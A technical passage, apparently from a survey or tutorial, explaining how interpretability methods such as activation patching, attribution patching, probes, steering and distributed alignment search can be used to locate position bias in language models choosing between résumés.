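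Suppose that $c = -0.4$ and $p = 1.0$. The model slightly favours $b$ based on résumé content, but it picks whichever candidate comes first. The log-odds of $a$ over $b$ are 0.6 when $a$ comes first, so the model makes the distorted choice of $a$, and −1.4 when $b$ comes first. The procedure for one attention head is as follows.

1. Run the model on the prompt with $b$ first and save the head's output. The log-odds is −1.4.
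2. Run the model on the prompt with $a$ first. The log-odds is 0.6.
3. Run the prompt with $a$ first again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers recompute. Suppose the log-odds is now 0.1.
4. Divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs: $(0.1 - 0.6)/(-1.4 - 0.6) = 0.25$.

By this measure, the head carries a quarter of the order effect. A share of 0 would mean the patch makes no difference, and a share of 1 would mean it fully reproduces the answer to the other prompt. A negative share means the head's response to the swap works against the bias. The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other head, and repeats the whole procedure for many pairs.

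Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching the whole residual stream at one layer and token first, then single heads and neurons, and finally the connections between them. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) illustrate the first stage in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two variants of each, one with a name or comment changed to contradict the code and one with the code changed to contradict the name or comment. They then patched the residual stream between matching versions in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Patching had its largest effect around layer 2 at the changed words (median share 1.01) and in layers 23 to 26 at the last token (median share 1.00). Around layers 10 and 11, a few other tokens had a median share of about a half.

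These shares add up to far more than 1 because the same information passes through several places on its way to the answer. In the résumé example, the shares of all the heads could likewise add up to more or less than 100%, so the quarter is not a portion of a fixed total.

Shares are also unreliable when the gap between the two runs is small. If $p$ is only 0.02, the gap is 0.04, and a patch that moves the log-odds by a trivial 0.02 seems to account for half the effect. Abdelsalam and colleagues checked their results by excluding pairs with a gap below 0.10. A study of order effects should do the same and report the raw change next to the share, particularly since $p$ passes through zero somewhere between good and poor options.

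The choice of metric also affects which components appear important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over the probability of one answer, partly because probability can miss components that reduce performance. The same change in log-odds also changes the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A fall in the log-odds from 4 to 2 lowers the probability from 98% to 88%, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%. A head with the same effect on the log-odds in both cases would look much more important in the second.

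Patching in only one direction can miss components. Copying activations from the run with $b$ first into the distorted run tests whether a component is necessary for the distortion, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call these *noising* and *denoising*, respectively. If either of two heads can produce the distortion alone, replacing one head's activations in the distorted run changes nothing, because the other still works, but copying either head's activations into the undistorted run creates the distortion. If the distortion needs both heads, only the test of necessity detects them.

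Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed, so its measured effect was about 30% of its real effect. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads in GPT-2 small, on a task where another team had already traced the responsible heads by hand. Using the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the correct name into the answer.

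### When the answers are letters

Many evaluations ask the model to answer A or B, with A always on top. If a researcher swaps the two résumés in such a prompt, the log-odds of A over B goes from $c + p$ to $-c + p$. With the values above, it rises from 0.6 to 1.4. The change is $2c$ in size because the position term cancels. Patching a head has no effect if its output is the same push towards the top option in both runs. The experiment would locate the components that evaluate the résumés, and a careless researcher could report them as the source of position bias.

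Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching traces only the difference between two prompts. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads, finds components that deal with who the leader is. It misses the components that establish that the answer should be a country, since these do the same thing in both runs.

In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a search query and two documents, asked whether the first document was more relevant than the second, and patched activations between the two document orders. "Yes" always picks the first document and "no" the second, so a constant pull towards the first document cancels out when the orders are compared. This suits their study of relevance, but it means that their map of important heads is not evidence about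 position bias.

The table shows what four designs trace, with $\ell$ again standing for the pull towards the letter A.

| Answer tokens | What changes between the prompts | Log-odds in the first prompt | Log-odds in the second prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' names | Order of the candidates | $c + p$ | $c - p$ | $p$ |
| Letters, A always on top | Order of the candidates | $c + p + \ell$ | $-c + p + \ell$ | $c$ |
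| Letters that move with the candidates | Order of the candidates | $c + p + \ell$ | $c - p + \ell$ | $p$ |
| Letters | Letters only, candidates stay in place | $c + p + \ell$ | $-c - p + \ell$ | $c + p$ |

Letters are therefore safe if each candidate keeps the same letter after the swap, so that B is printed above A in the second prompt. No design with letters traces $\ell$, because a constant push towards the token "A" is present in both runs whatever the researcher rearranges.

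Even the designs that trace $p$ can miss an early stage of the mechanism. Suppose the model first selects the first or second place, then looks up the name there. A component that holds this selection has a log-odds for first place over second of 0.6 when $a$ comes first and 1.4 when $b$ does. Patching its value from the $b$-first run into the $a$-first run raises the log-odds of $a$ from 0.6 to 1.4, which gives a share of −0.4. The component appears to oppose the bias, although it holds the entire pull towards first place. Patching detects the position effect only later, where the model combines the place with a name.

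A researcher can detect such a component by replacing its output with the same fixed value in both orders and recomputing both terms. Suppose the log-odds of the first option over the second are 0.6 and 1.4 in the two orders, and the replacement lowers them to 0.1 and 0.9. The position term drops from 1.0 to 0.5 and the content term stays at −0.4, so the component supplied half of the bias and none of the preference. The test works for both names and letters, but with letters the researcher needs the four prompts described earlier to separate $p$ from $\ell$.

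### What to put in a component's place

The result of that test depends on the value to which the component's output is fixed. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of prompts, and *resample ablation* uses its value on one other prompt, as in the patching procedure above. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer values from a contrasting prompt, because zero has no special meaning inside a model and is more likely to cause the unnatural states mentioned earlier. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for models that score answers, recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting prompt is available.

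Mean ablation misses effects that are the same on every prompt, which is a particular problem when studying position bias. If a head adds 0.5 to the first option's log-odds on every prompt, its average output includes that 0.5. Replacing the output with the average leaves the bias unchanged, so the head looks irrelevant.

The average used in mean ablation has to come from prompts on which the pull differs. Since the pull in the résumé experiments reversed with quality, averaging over equal numbers of strong and weak pairs would roughly cancel it. This averaging would also remove information about quality, which is a reason to check $c$ as well as $p$ after the replacement. If zero ablation and this kind of mean ablation give similar results for a head, those results are less likely to come from an unnatural value.

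Some early work created the contrasting run by adding random noise to the model's representation of key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". When they patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as swapping words did. In GPT-2 small, noise made one attention head appear to harm performance on a task it is known to help with. They tentatively suggest that noise pushes the model into states that normal text never produces. Studies of order effects don't need noise, because both orders of a pair are ordinary prompts.

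### Matching tokens and tracing paths

Swapping two résumés changes the token at nearly every position between the instructions and the question. This causes no difficulty when patching at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, because that token has the same role in both runs. Patching inside the résumés is harder, even when they have the same length.

Matching tokens by candidate lets the researcher patch between the two orders without changing a résumé's content. The researcher copies the activations for $a$'s résumé in second place onto $a$'s résumé in first place. If the answer changes, the earlier layers must have stored something about place or context on the résumé's own tokens. Matching by place can change the content as well as the order. In an early layer, copying the residual stream from the first résumé in one run to the first résumé in the other roughly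 replaces $a$'s résumé with $b$'s, so the model has two copies of $b$'s.

The tokens of the second résumé can receive information from the first, so $a$'s activations from the second position may include a comparison with $b$ as well as information about position, and any effect of patching them could come from either. If a later head attends more to early tokens, patching does not move its bias, because that bias depends on the position and not on the copied vector.

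Software that matches tokens automatically can hide these problems. When prompts differ in length, the *reward-lens* library copies activations token by token up to the shorter length. This is reasonable when the texts share a long opening, but in swapped résumés it would pair unrelated words. Liu and colleagues cut both documents to the length of the shorter one, which keeps the boundaries aligned but may remove evidence the model would have used.

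Once patching has picked out several components, the next step is to find out how they are connected. Ordinary patching lets a change in one head affect everything after it. *Path patching* lets the change reach only one chosen component. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can swap the contribution of an early head $A$ inside the input of a later head $C$:

$$x_C' = x_C - h_A + h_A'$$

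Here $x_C$ is $C$'s normal input, $h_A$ is $A$'s output in the same run, and $h_A'$ is $A$'s output in the run with the other order. All components between $A$ and $C$ keep their original values. $C$ then recomputes its output, and the rest of the model runs with that new output.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same when a researcher patches whole components, and that only path patching can distinguish. In the first, head $A$ affects the answer solely through $C$. In the second, $A$ affects the answer directly, while $C$ reads from $A$ and strengthens or weakens the signal. The difference matters for a repair, because blocking the path from $A$ to $C$ would stop $A$'s influence in the first case but only change its size in the second.

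### Estimating effects from gradients

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each of them on 200 pairs takes over 200,000 runs of the model. Single neurons would take far more. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects for a pair from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the slope of the output with respect to every internal value. Let $M$ be the logit difference, $x$ the component's current output and $\delta$ the change that the patch would make to it. The estimate is

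$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_x M \cdot \delta,$$

the slope times the size of the step. It is accurate if the logit difference changes in a straight line as the component's output moves from its old value to its new one.

Attribution patching can misjudge a head's effect when the log-odds does not change linearly as the patch is applied. Let $t$ be the fraction of the patch applied to the head that accounts for a quarter of the order effect, and suppose the log-odds follows the curve $0.6 - 0.2t - 0.3t^2$. At $t = 1$ the log-odds is 0.1, as before, so the true effect is −0.5. But the slope at $t = 0$ is −0.2, so attribution patching would estimate the effect as −0.2 and attribute a tenth of the order effect to the head instead of a quarter.

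*Integrated gradients* corrects for such curves by averaging the slope along the whole path:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla_x M(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \, dt$$

In the example this gives exactly −0.5. In practice researchers average over a limited number of points, and each point needs its own backward pass. Another option is to add the next term of the expansion, which depends on the curvature $H$ of the logit difference:

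$$\hat{\Delta}_{2} = \nabla_x M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Zhang and Wang (2026) developed this second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* and tested it on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of plain attribution patching was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4. It ranked the head 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th, so a researcher who followed up only the top 20 heads by attribution would have missed it.

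| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction, one step | Second-order correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recalling the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual knowledge | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, recalling the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The corrections worked well for GPT-2 and Llama on the task with names. In the small Pythia model, a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual knowledge, neither the correction nor integrated gradients helped much, though Zhang and Wang could run integrated gradients only on the smaller models. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so errors of around 50% after five steps are hard to explain by smooth curvature alone.

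The size of the second term relative to the first, $|\delta^{\top} H \delta| / (2|\hat{\Delta}|)$, can also warn of an inaccurate estimate. For the head in the example above, the omitted second term is 1.5 times as large as the estimate. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of those were false alarms.

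A different correction uses exact patching on a small sample. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components have attribution errors of the same sign on a single prompt, so the median error in a sample can be used to correct the rest. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates. Each component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same task. Corrections learned from a few earlier prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task.

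Order effects may be a harder case than any of these tests. Zhang and Wang changed one token or one name at a time, but swapping two résumés changes hundreds of tokens and can change a component's output much more. The recurring errors that Zhang and colleagues exploit might also change sign between good and poor options, as $p$ does, so the sample of exact measurements should include both. For now, gradients are best used to shortlist components, with exact patching for every component on the shortlist and a random sample of the others.

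### Reading the logits without intervening

Two common methods show how an answer builds up inside the model without changing anything. *Direct logit attribution* splits the logit difference into each component's direct contribution, as described earlier. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the vectors with which the model computes the logits of the two names, a head with output $h$ at the last token contributes

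$$d = (u_a - u_b) \cdot h$$

to the logit difference, apart from the final rescaling. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to the residual stream after each layer, as though the model had to answer at that point.

Running both orders lets us split these readouts into content and position parts, as with the full log-odds. If a head contributes 0.5 towards $a$ when $a$ comes first and −0.3 when $b$ does, its position part is half the difference, 0.4, and its content part is half the sum, 0.1. Unlike the shares from patching, the position parts of all components add up to $p$. This split also avoids the letter-answer trap. When A is always on top, half the sum gives the head's part of $p + \ell$, and half the difference gives its content part. The logit lens can similarly show the layer at which the position term first appears in the answer.

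These readouts miss components that act through others. Liu and colleagues found two heads in Llama 3.1 8B with especially large patching effects at the last token, one in layer 15 and one in layer 31. When they converted the heads' outputs to logits, the top token for the layer 31 head was consistently "yes" or "no", while the top tokens for the layer 15 head looked almost random. Liu and colleagues suggest that later layers have to process the layer 15 head's output before it affects the answer.

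Direct logit attribution could also miss a head that detects which résumé came first. Intermediate layers may store information in a form that the final conversion to logits does not fit, so a position effect may exist in layer 10 even if the logit lens shows none. A large direct contribution shows which component writes the biased answer, but patching is still needed to find what makes it do so.

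### Circuits and faithfulness

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that a researcher claims is responsible for a behaviour. Automatic methods score every connection, usually with a form of attribution patching, and keep the strongest ones. Most of these methods add up a connection's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show that this can distort the ranking. If a connection raises the logit difference at one token and lowers it at another, its scores can cancel to a total near zero. A connection with a small effect at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. In GPT-2 small, cancellation changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, while repeating the same method on different subsets of the data changed only 4%.

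A head's effects seem likely to cancel in an order-swapped pair, where the head may raise $a$'s score at the first résumé and lower it at the second. Haklay and colleagues keep the positions separate. They also separate a head's incoming connections by which of three vectors they feed. The head sets its attention weights by comparing a *query* vector at the current token with a *key* vector at each earlier token, and it copies *value* vectors. Separate scores for keys and values could show whether order affects how much a head attends to a résumé or what it copies from there.

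For texts of different lengths, they use a *schema* that divides every prompt into labelled spans, and they add up the scores within each span. A schema for the hiring prompt might consist of the instructions, the first résumé, the second résumé and the question. The spans must come in the same order in every example. Labels such as "first résumé" keep their order when the résumés are swapped, but "Emily's résumé" does not, so the method can compare places in the prompt but can't follow a candidate from one place to the other. In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, circuits that distinguished positions matched the full model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that didn't.

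*Faithfulness* measures how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces by itself. The researcher ablates every connection outside the circuit and compares the score $M$ with that of the full model:

$$F(C) = \frac{M(C)}{M(\text{full model})}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the same score as the full model. Values can exceed 1 because the circuit may leave out components that worked against the behaviour. Haklay and colleagues also report how often the circuit's final token matches the full model's, which is a stricter measure.

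For preference distortion, the result depends heavily on the choice of $M$. In the running example, the full model has a log-odds of 0.6 with $a$ first. A circuit with $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0$ has the same log-odds on that prompt and would score 100%, even though it contains only 60% of the position term and none of the preference that position overrides. Using the gap between the two orders, $2p$, as the score gives the correct 60%. Checking whether the final tokens match would not reveal the problem here, because the circuit and the full model both pick the first candidate in each order. Their choices would differ on pairs with a robust preference, where the full model picks the same candidate in either order.

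A claim about distortion therefore needs separate faithfulness scores for $p$ and $c$. It is best to sum the circuit's scores and the full model's scores over many pairs before dividing, and to score good and poor options separately, so that near-zero or opposite values of $p$ don't dominate the average. The ablation method also affects the score, and the circuit itself can change with the prompts used to find it.

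Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, and removing the circuit from the full model tests whether it is necessary. Liu and colleagues ran only the second test. Replacing 80 selected heads with their averages lowered Llama's score for judging single documents from 0.91 to 0.47, about chance, while replacing 80 random heads left it at 0.91. They say they cannot claim these heads are sufficient for the task.

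## Finding the directions and features that carry position or identity

Suppose patching shows that one attention head carries a quarter of the order effect. The head might mark which résumé came first, encode that the first résumé is strong, or raise the score of one candidate's name. All three signals could change when the résumés swap places, and patching copies them together. A head in Llama 3.1 8B can write to 128 independent dimensions of the residual stream, so it can carry several signals. Several heads can also share one signal.

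To separate signals, researchers look for *directions*, which are vectors of length 1. The dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ points along a direction $v$. If a model stores "listed first" or "candidate is a woman" along a direction, a researcher can read or change that value without changing the parts of the activation at right angles to it. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the assumption that models store concepts this way.

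### Linear probes

A *linear probe* predicts a property from an activation:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples and test them on new ones. For a résumé pair, $x$ could be the residual stream at the last token of each résumé, labelled 1 for the first résumé and 0 for the second. This probe would almost certainly succeed, because hundreds more tokens come before the second résumé than before the first. A probe for gender would probably succeed too, at least near the name. Success means that a weighted sum can extract the information, but the model may not use it when it chooses.

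Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use a thought experiment to illustrate how a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use. They add one neuron to a language model. Its value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model answers every prompt exactly as the old one did.

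Probes can also succeed by recognising examples from their training data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied phrases with a customary order, such as "men and women". They trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how strongly one order dominates in ordinary text, using 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages. They kept all eight translations of a pair in the same data split, so no probe was tested on a pair it had been trained on in another language. A résumé study should likewise keep both orders of a pair and all its name versions in the same split.

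### Differences of means, steering and removal

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract one average from another. To find a direction for place, a researcher records the activation at the end of each résumé $i$ when it is listed first and again when it is listed second:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{\text{first}} - x_i^{\text{second}}\right), \qquad v = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

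Each résumé appears in both averages, so most of its content cancels. For gender, the researcher compares the same résumés with women's and men's names, using many names so that no single name dominates.

The difference of means can point in a different direction from a probe's weights. Suppose one coordinate of the activation contains a place signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to remove the noise, so its weights are proportional to $(1, -1)$. The difference of means is proportional to $(1, 0)$, because only the first coordinate changes with place. Adding the probe's weights to the activation would also change the second coordinate, which does not depend on place.

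Researchers can then intervene on the direction by steering or removal:

$$\text{steering: } x' = x + \lambda v, \qquad \text{removal: } x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

Steering moves the activation along the direction by $\lambda$. Removal sets the value along the direction to zero or to an average. In the running example ($c = -0.4$, $p = 1.0$), suppose removing the place direction lowers the position term to 0.2 and leaves the content term unchanged. The log-odds of the first option over the second become −0.2 with $a$ first and 0.6 with $b$ first, so the model picks $b$ in both orders instead of whichever candidate comes first. This would be good evidence that the direction carries most of the distortion.

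Steering shows that a direction can change the model's choice, but removing the direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. For example, at the last token, adding the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of "Emily" will always favour Emily, whether or not the model represents her place in the list. In the study of fixed phrases, Yang and colleagues averaged the weights of five probes and added the resulting direction at layer 14, which changed the model's probabilities for the two word orders.

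### A preference direction in Gemma

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a probe and steering to look for the signal a model uses to value its options. They gave Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, pairs of tasks and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks ranged from competition mathematics to harmful requests. They turned the choices into a score for each task using the utility method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then trained a probe to predict a task's score from the residual stream at the end of a prompt containing only that task.

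The probe's predictions correlated with the scores of new tasks at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the training data did not include the test topic. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the figures were 0.94 and 0.87. A probe could do fairly well by recognising topics the model tends to like, so Gilg and colleagues trained a comparison probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model and found that it was less accurate.

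A stricter test kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. The researchers wrote benign versions of 500 harmful tasks and gave Gemma a response that fulfilled each request. Under the model's default character, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the benign ones, but it scored them 1.15 higher when the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The comparison probe scored the harmful versions lower in both cases. So the direction seems to follow what the model currently favours, and the wording of the task alone does not explain the probe's scores.

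Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 23 by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. They tested 150 pairs, each in both orders. As the steering strength rose from −6% to +6% of the residual stream's average norm, the share of choices for the task with the added direction rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They had picked the layer using 50 pairs that overlapped slightly with the 150, and they chose the range of strengths after seeing the results. Neither choice is likely to explain such a large effect.

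Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. The layer where information is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses it. When both tasks were benign, steering a single task down could fully control the choice, but steering it up had only a small effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most benign tasks highly, so there is little room for an increase.

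A shift from 1% to 99% is about 9 units of log-odds, several times the size of the position term estimated earlier for Claude 3 Haiku (about −1.7). A shift that large would override most order effects, and it may be much larger than the difference between two tasks in normal use. Steering along the direction might also make a task more prominent rather than more valued, which would have the same effect on choices. The probe's training on single tasks and the reversal under the evil character are evidence against this, but neither rules it out as an explanation of the steering result.

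These experiments concern the content term. Gilg and colleagues randomised the order when they measured preferences and pooled both orders when they steered, so position averages out. But the same direction could help locate a position bias. If a résumé's score along that direction rises when the résumé moves from second to first place, position affects the value the model assigns to the candidate. If the score stays the same, position may act later, when the model compares the two values.

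Steering one résumé at a time would test whether the model weights the two options unevenly. If the first option's weight $w_1$ is larger than the second's weight $w_2$, steering the first résumé should shift the log-odds more than steering the second by the same amount. A researcher could also change only the name on a résumé and see whether the score changes. Before either experiment, the researcher would have to check that the direction predicts choices between job candidates, because it comes from tasks that Gemma would carry out itself.

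### Distributed alignment search

Steering tests whether a direction moves the answer, but a named variable such as "selected place" should also take particular values and have predictable consequences. *Interchange interventions* test for this by copying the value along a direction from a source prompt into a base prompt:

$$x_{\text{base}}' = x_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot x_{\text{source}} - v \cdot x_{\text{base}})\,v$$

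This is activation patching restricted to one direction. Researchers can copy several directions at once, which together form a *subspace*.

In the earlier example, a model selects a place in the list and then looks up the name there. In the base prompt, Emily comes first and Daniel second, and the model picks Emily. In the source prompt, Maria comes first and Tom second, and the model picks Tom. If the direction carries the selected place, copying its value from the source prompt into the base prompt should make the model answer "Daniel". If it carries the selected name, the answer should move towards "Tom".

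*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the direction by training. The researcher writes down a small causal model of the task, uses it to work out the answer $y^*$ that each patch should produce, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P(y^* \mid \text{base prompt, patched activation}).$$

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer. If the predictions hold across all relevant patches, the small model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that its variables correspond to parts of the network that behave the same way under intervention.

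An identity bias is harder to test this way because a name may shift the log-odds without changing the choice. One solution is to train the direction on a task where gender determines the answer, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The researcher can then copy the gender value between résumés and measure the change in the content term. This would also avoid training the direction to produce the bias under study.

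### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed even where the network does not use the variable. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The unit $h_1$ is called *disconnected* because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit $h_2$ is called *dormant* because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ both varies with the input and affects the output.

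Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Copying $h_3$ gives the same output, but this patch works by using the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task that involves position. Mary and John go to a store, and then John gives something to someone. The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to earlier work, the model detects whether the repeated name came first or second and uses this to copy the other name. They trained directions to carry that position, then patched between sentences that introduced the names in opposite orders. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference would mean that the two names had equal logits on average.

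| What the patch copies | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

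Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying one learned direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions cannot affect the output. The learned direction depended heavily on those dimensions. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its unreadable part, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful representation of position.

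In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that even the genuine direction in the toy network, $h_3$, has a part that cannot affect the output. When they remove that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. The test would therefore reject the direction Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

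This objection depends on a choice of scale. The calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1 to make the result worse, but rescaling makes the patched output exactly 5. The false direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. So the test cannot identify the genuine direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. The toy network has a single output, which only one direction of the hidden layer can affect. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the toy result does not show that the test fails in GPT-2.

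Their second objection is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently moves the logit difference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. For the same reason, the change in logit difference seems the better measure for position bias.

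The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% in the MLP. Single heads in that layer scored 0%, and the two heads known to matter most scored under 20% together. Searching for a single head that represents position would have failed here, even though one direction in the residual stream worked well.

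The remaining disagreement is about what a patch should show. Wu and colleagues are interested in any causal structure in the network, including structure that ordinary inputs don't activate. A study of preference distortion is meant to explain why the model picked the wrong candidate on an ordinary prompt, so a pathway that only the patch activates cannot be the reason.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

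The MLP result raises a general puzzle, because one direction had a larger effect than the activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let $g$ be the slope and $\Delta$ the change in activation from attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching the whole activation as $g \cdot \Delta$. The same estimate for patching along $v$ is

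$$e(v) \approx (g \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta).$$

The effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole patch, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest have a combined effect of the opposite sign. For example, if $g = (1, 0)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$, the whole patch has an effect of 1. A direction 22.5 degrees from $g$, towards $\Delta$, has an effect of 1.21, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21.

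The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so training tends to find such parts. In a test with film reviews on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as switching the entire review did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, rewarding the patch for matching the effect of the full switch instead of exceeding it. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned effects close to those of the full switch. Ordinary DAS also showed effects at places inside the network where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

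Having a larger effect than the whole activation does not by itself discredit a direction. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which both sides accept, also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). But the excess is not evidence of a better explanation. If a learned "listed first" direction has twice the effect of copying the whole activation, the researcher should report both numbers and attribute only the smaller effect to the model.

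### How much freedom the search should have

DAS normally looks for linear directions, but some concepts might be encoded nonlinearly. To allow for this, researchers can train a flexible, reversible function that transforms the activation, swap the variable's value, and then convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this function is unrestricted, any algorithm can count as a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that, in each layer, every possible answer has some activation that produces it.

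If every prompt has its own activation, a flexible enough function can act as a lookup table. It can identify the prompt from the activation, compute the proposed algorithm's answer, and return an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the function performed.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with the repeated name, using small Pythia language models. Flexible functions reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, and high accuracy on trained models too small to solve the task. With straight directions, accuracy followed the model's ability much more closely as training progressed. The flexible functions failed when the training and test sentences used different names, so testing on new names is a useful check. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how much flexibility to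 allow, but they recommend linear methods where there is reason to think the concept is linear.

Assuming a linear form is a reasonable starting point for position and gender. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in a non-linear form, though some variables need several dimensions. If the most accurate account of position bias requires a very flexible function, that function is suspect.

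Linear methods have a related problem, the main subject of *Parasite Features*. If the model with the unused gender neuron also had a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are", a learned direction halfway between the two would let a patch from "the man" to "the woman" change the verb from "is" to "are". The model would then appear to make verbs agree with gender. Unlike the dormant unit in the toy network, the verb direction is active in normal use, but nothing in the model connects it to gender. Experiments with DAS found combinations of this kind in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps slightly more flexible than the usual rotations.

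In a résumé study, directions that separate first-listed from second-listed résumés are easy to find, and so are directions that favour "Emily" over "Daniel". Distributed alignment search (DAS) could combine them and make position appear to control the choice when it doesn't. A researcher can estimate how easily this happens by training the same search as if a variable that should be irrelevant, such as whether the candidate's phone number is odd, decided the answer. If that search scores nearly as well, a high score for position is weak evidence that the model uses it to choose.

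### Sparse features and attribution graphs

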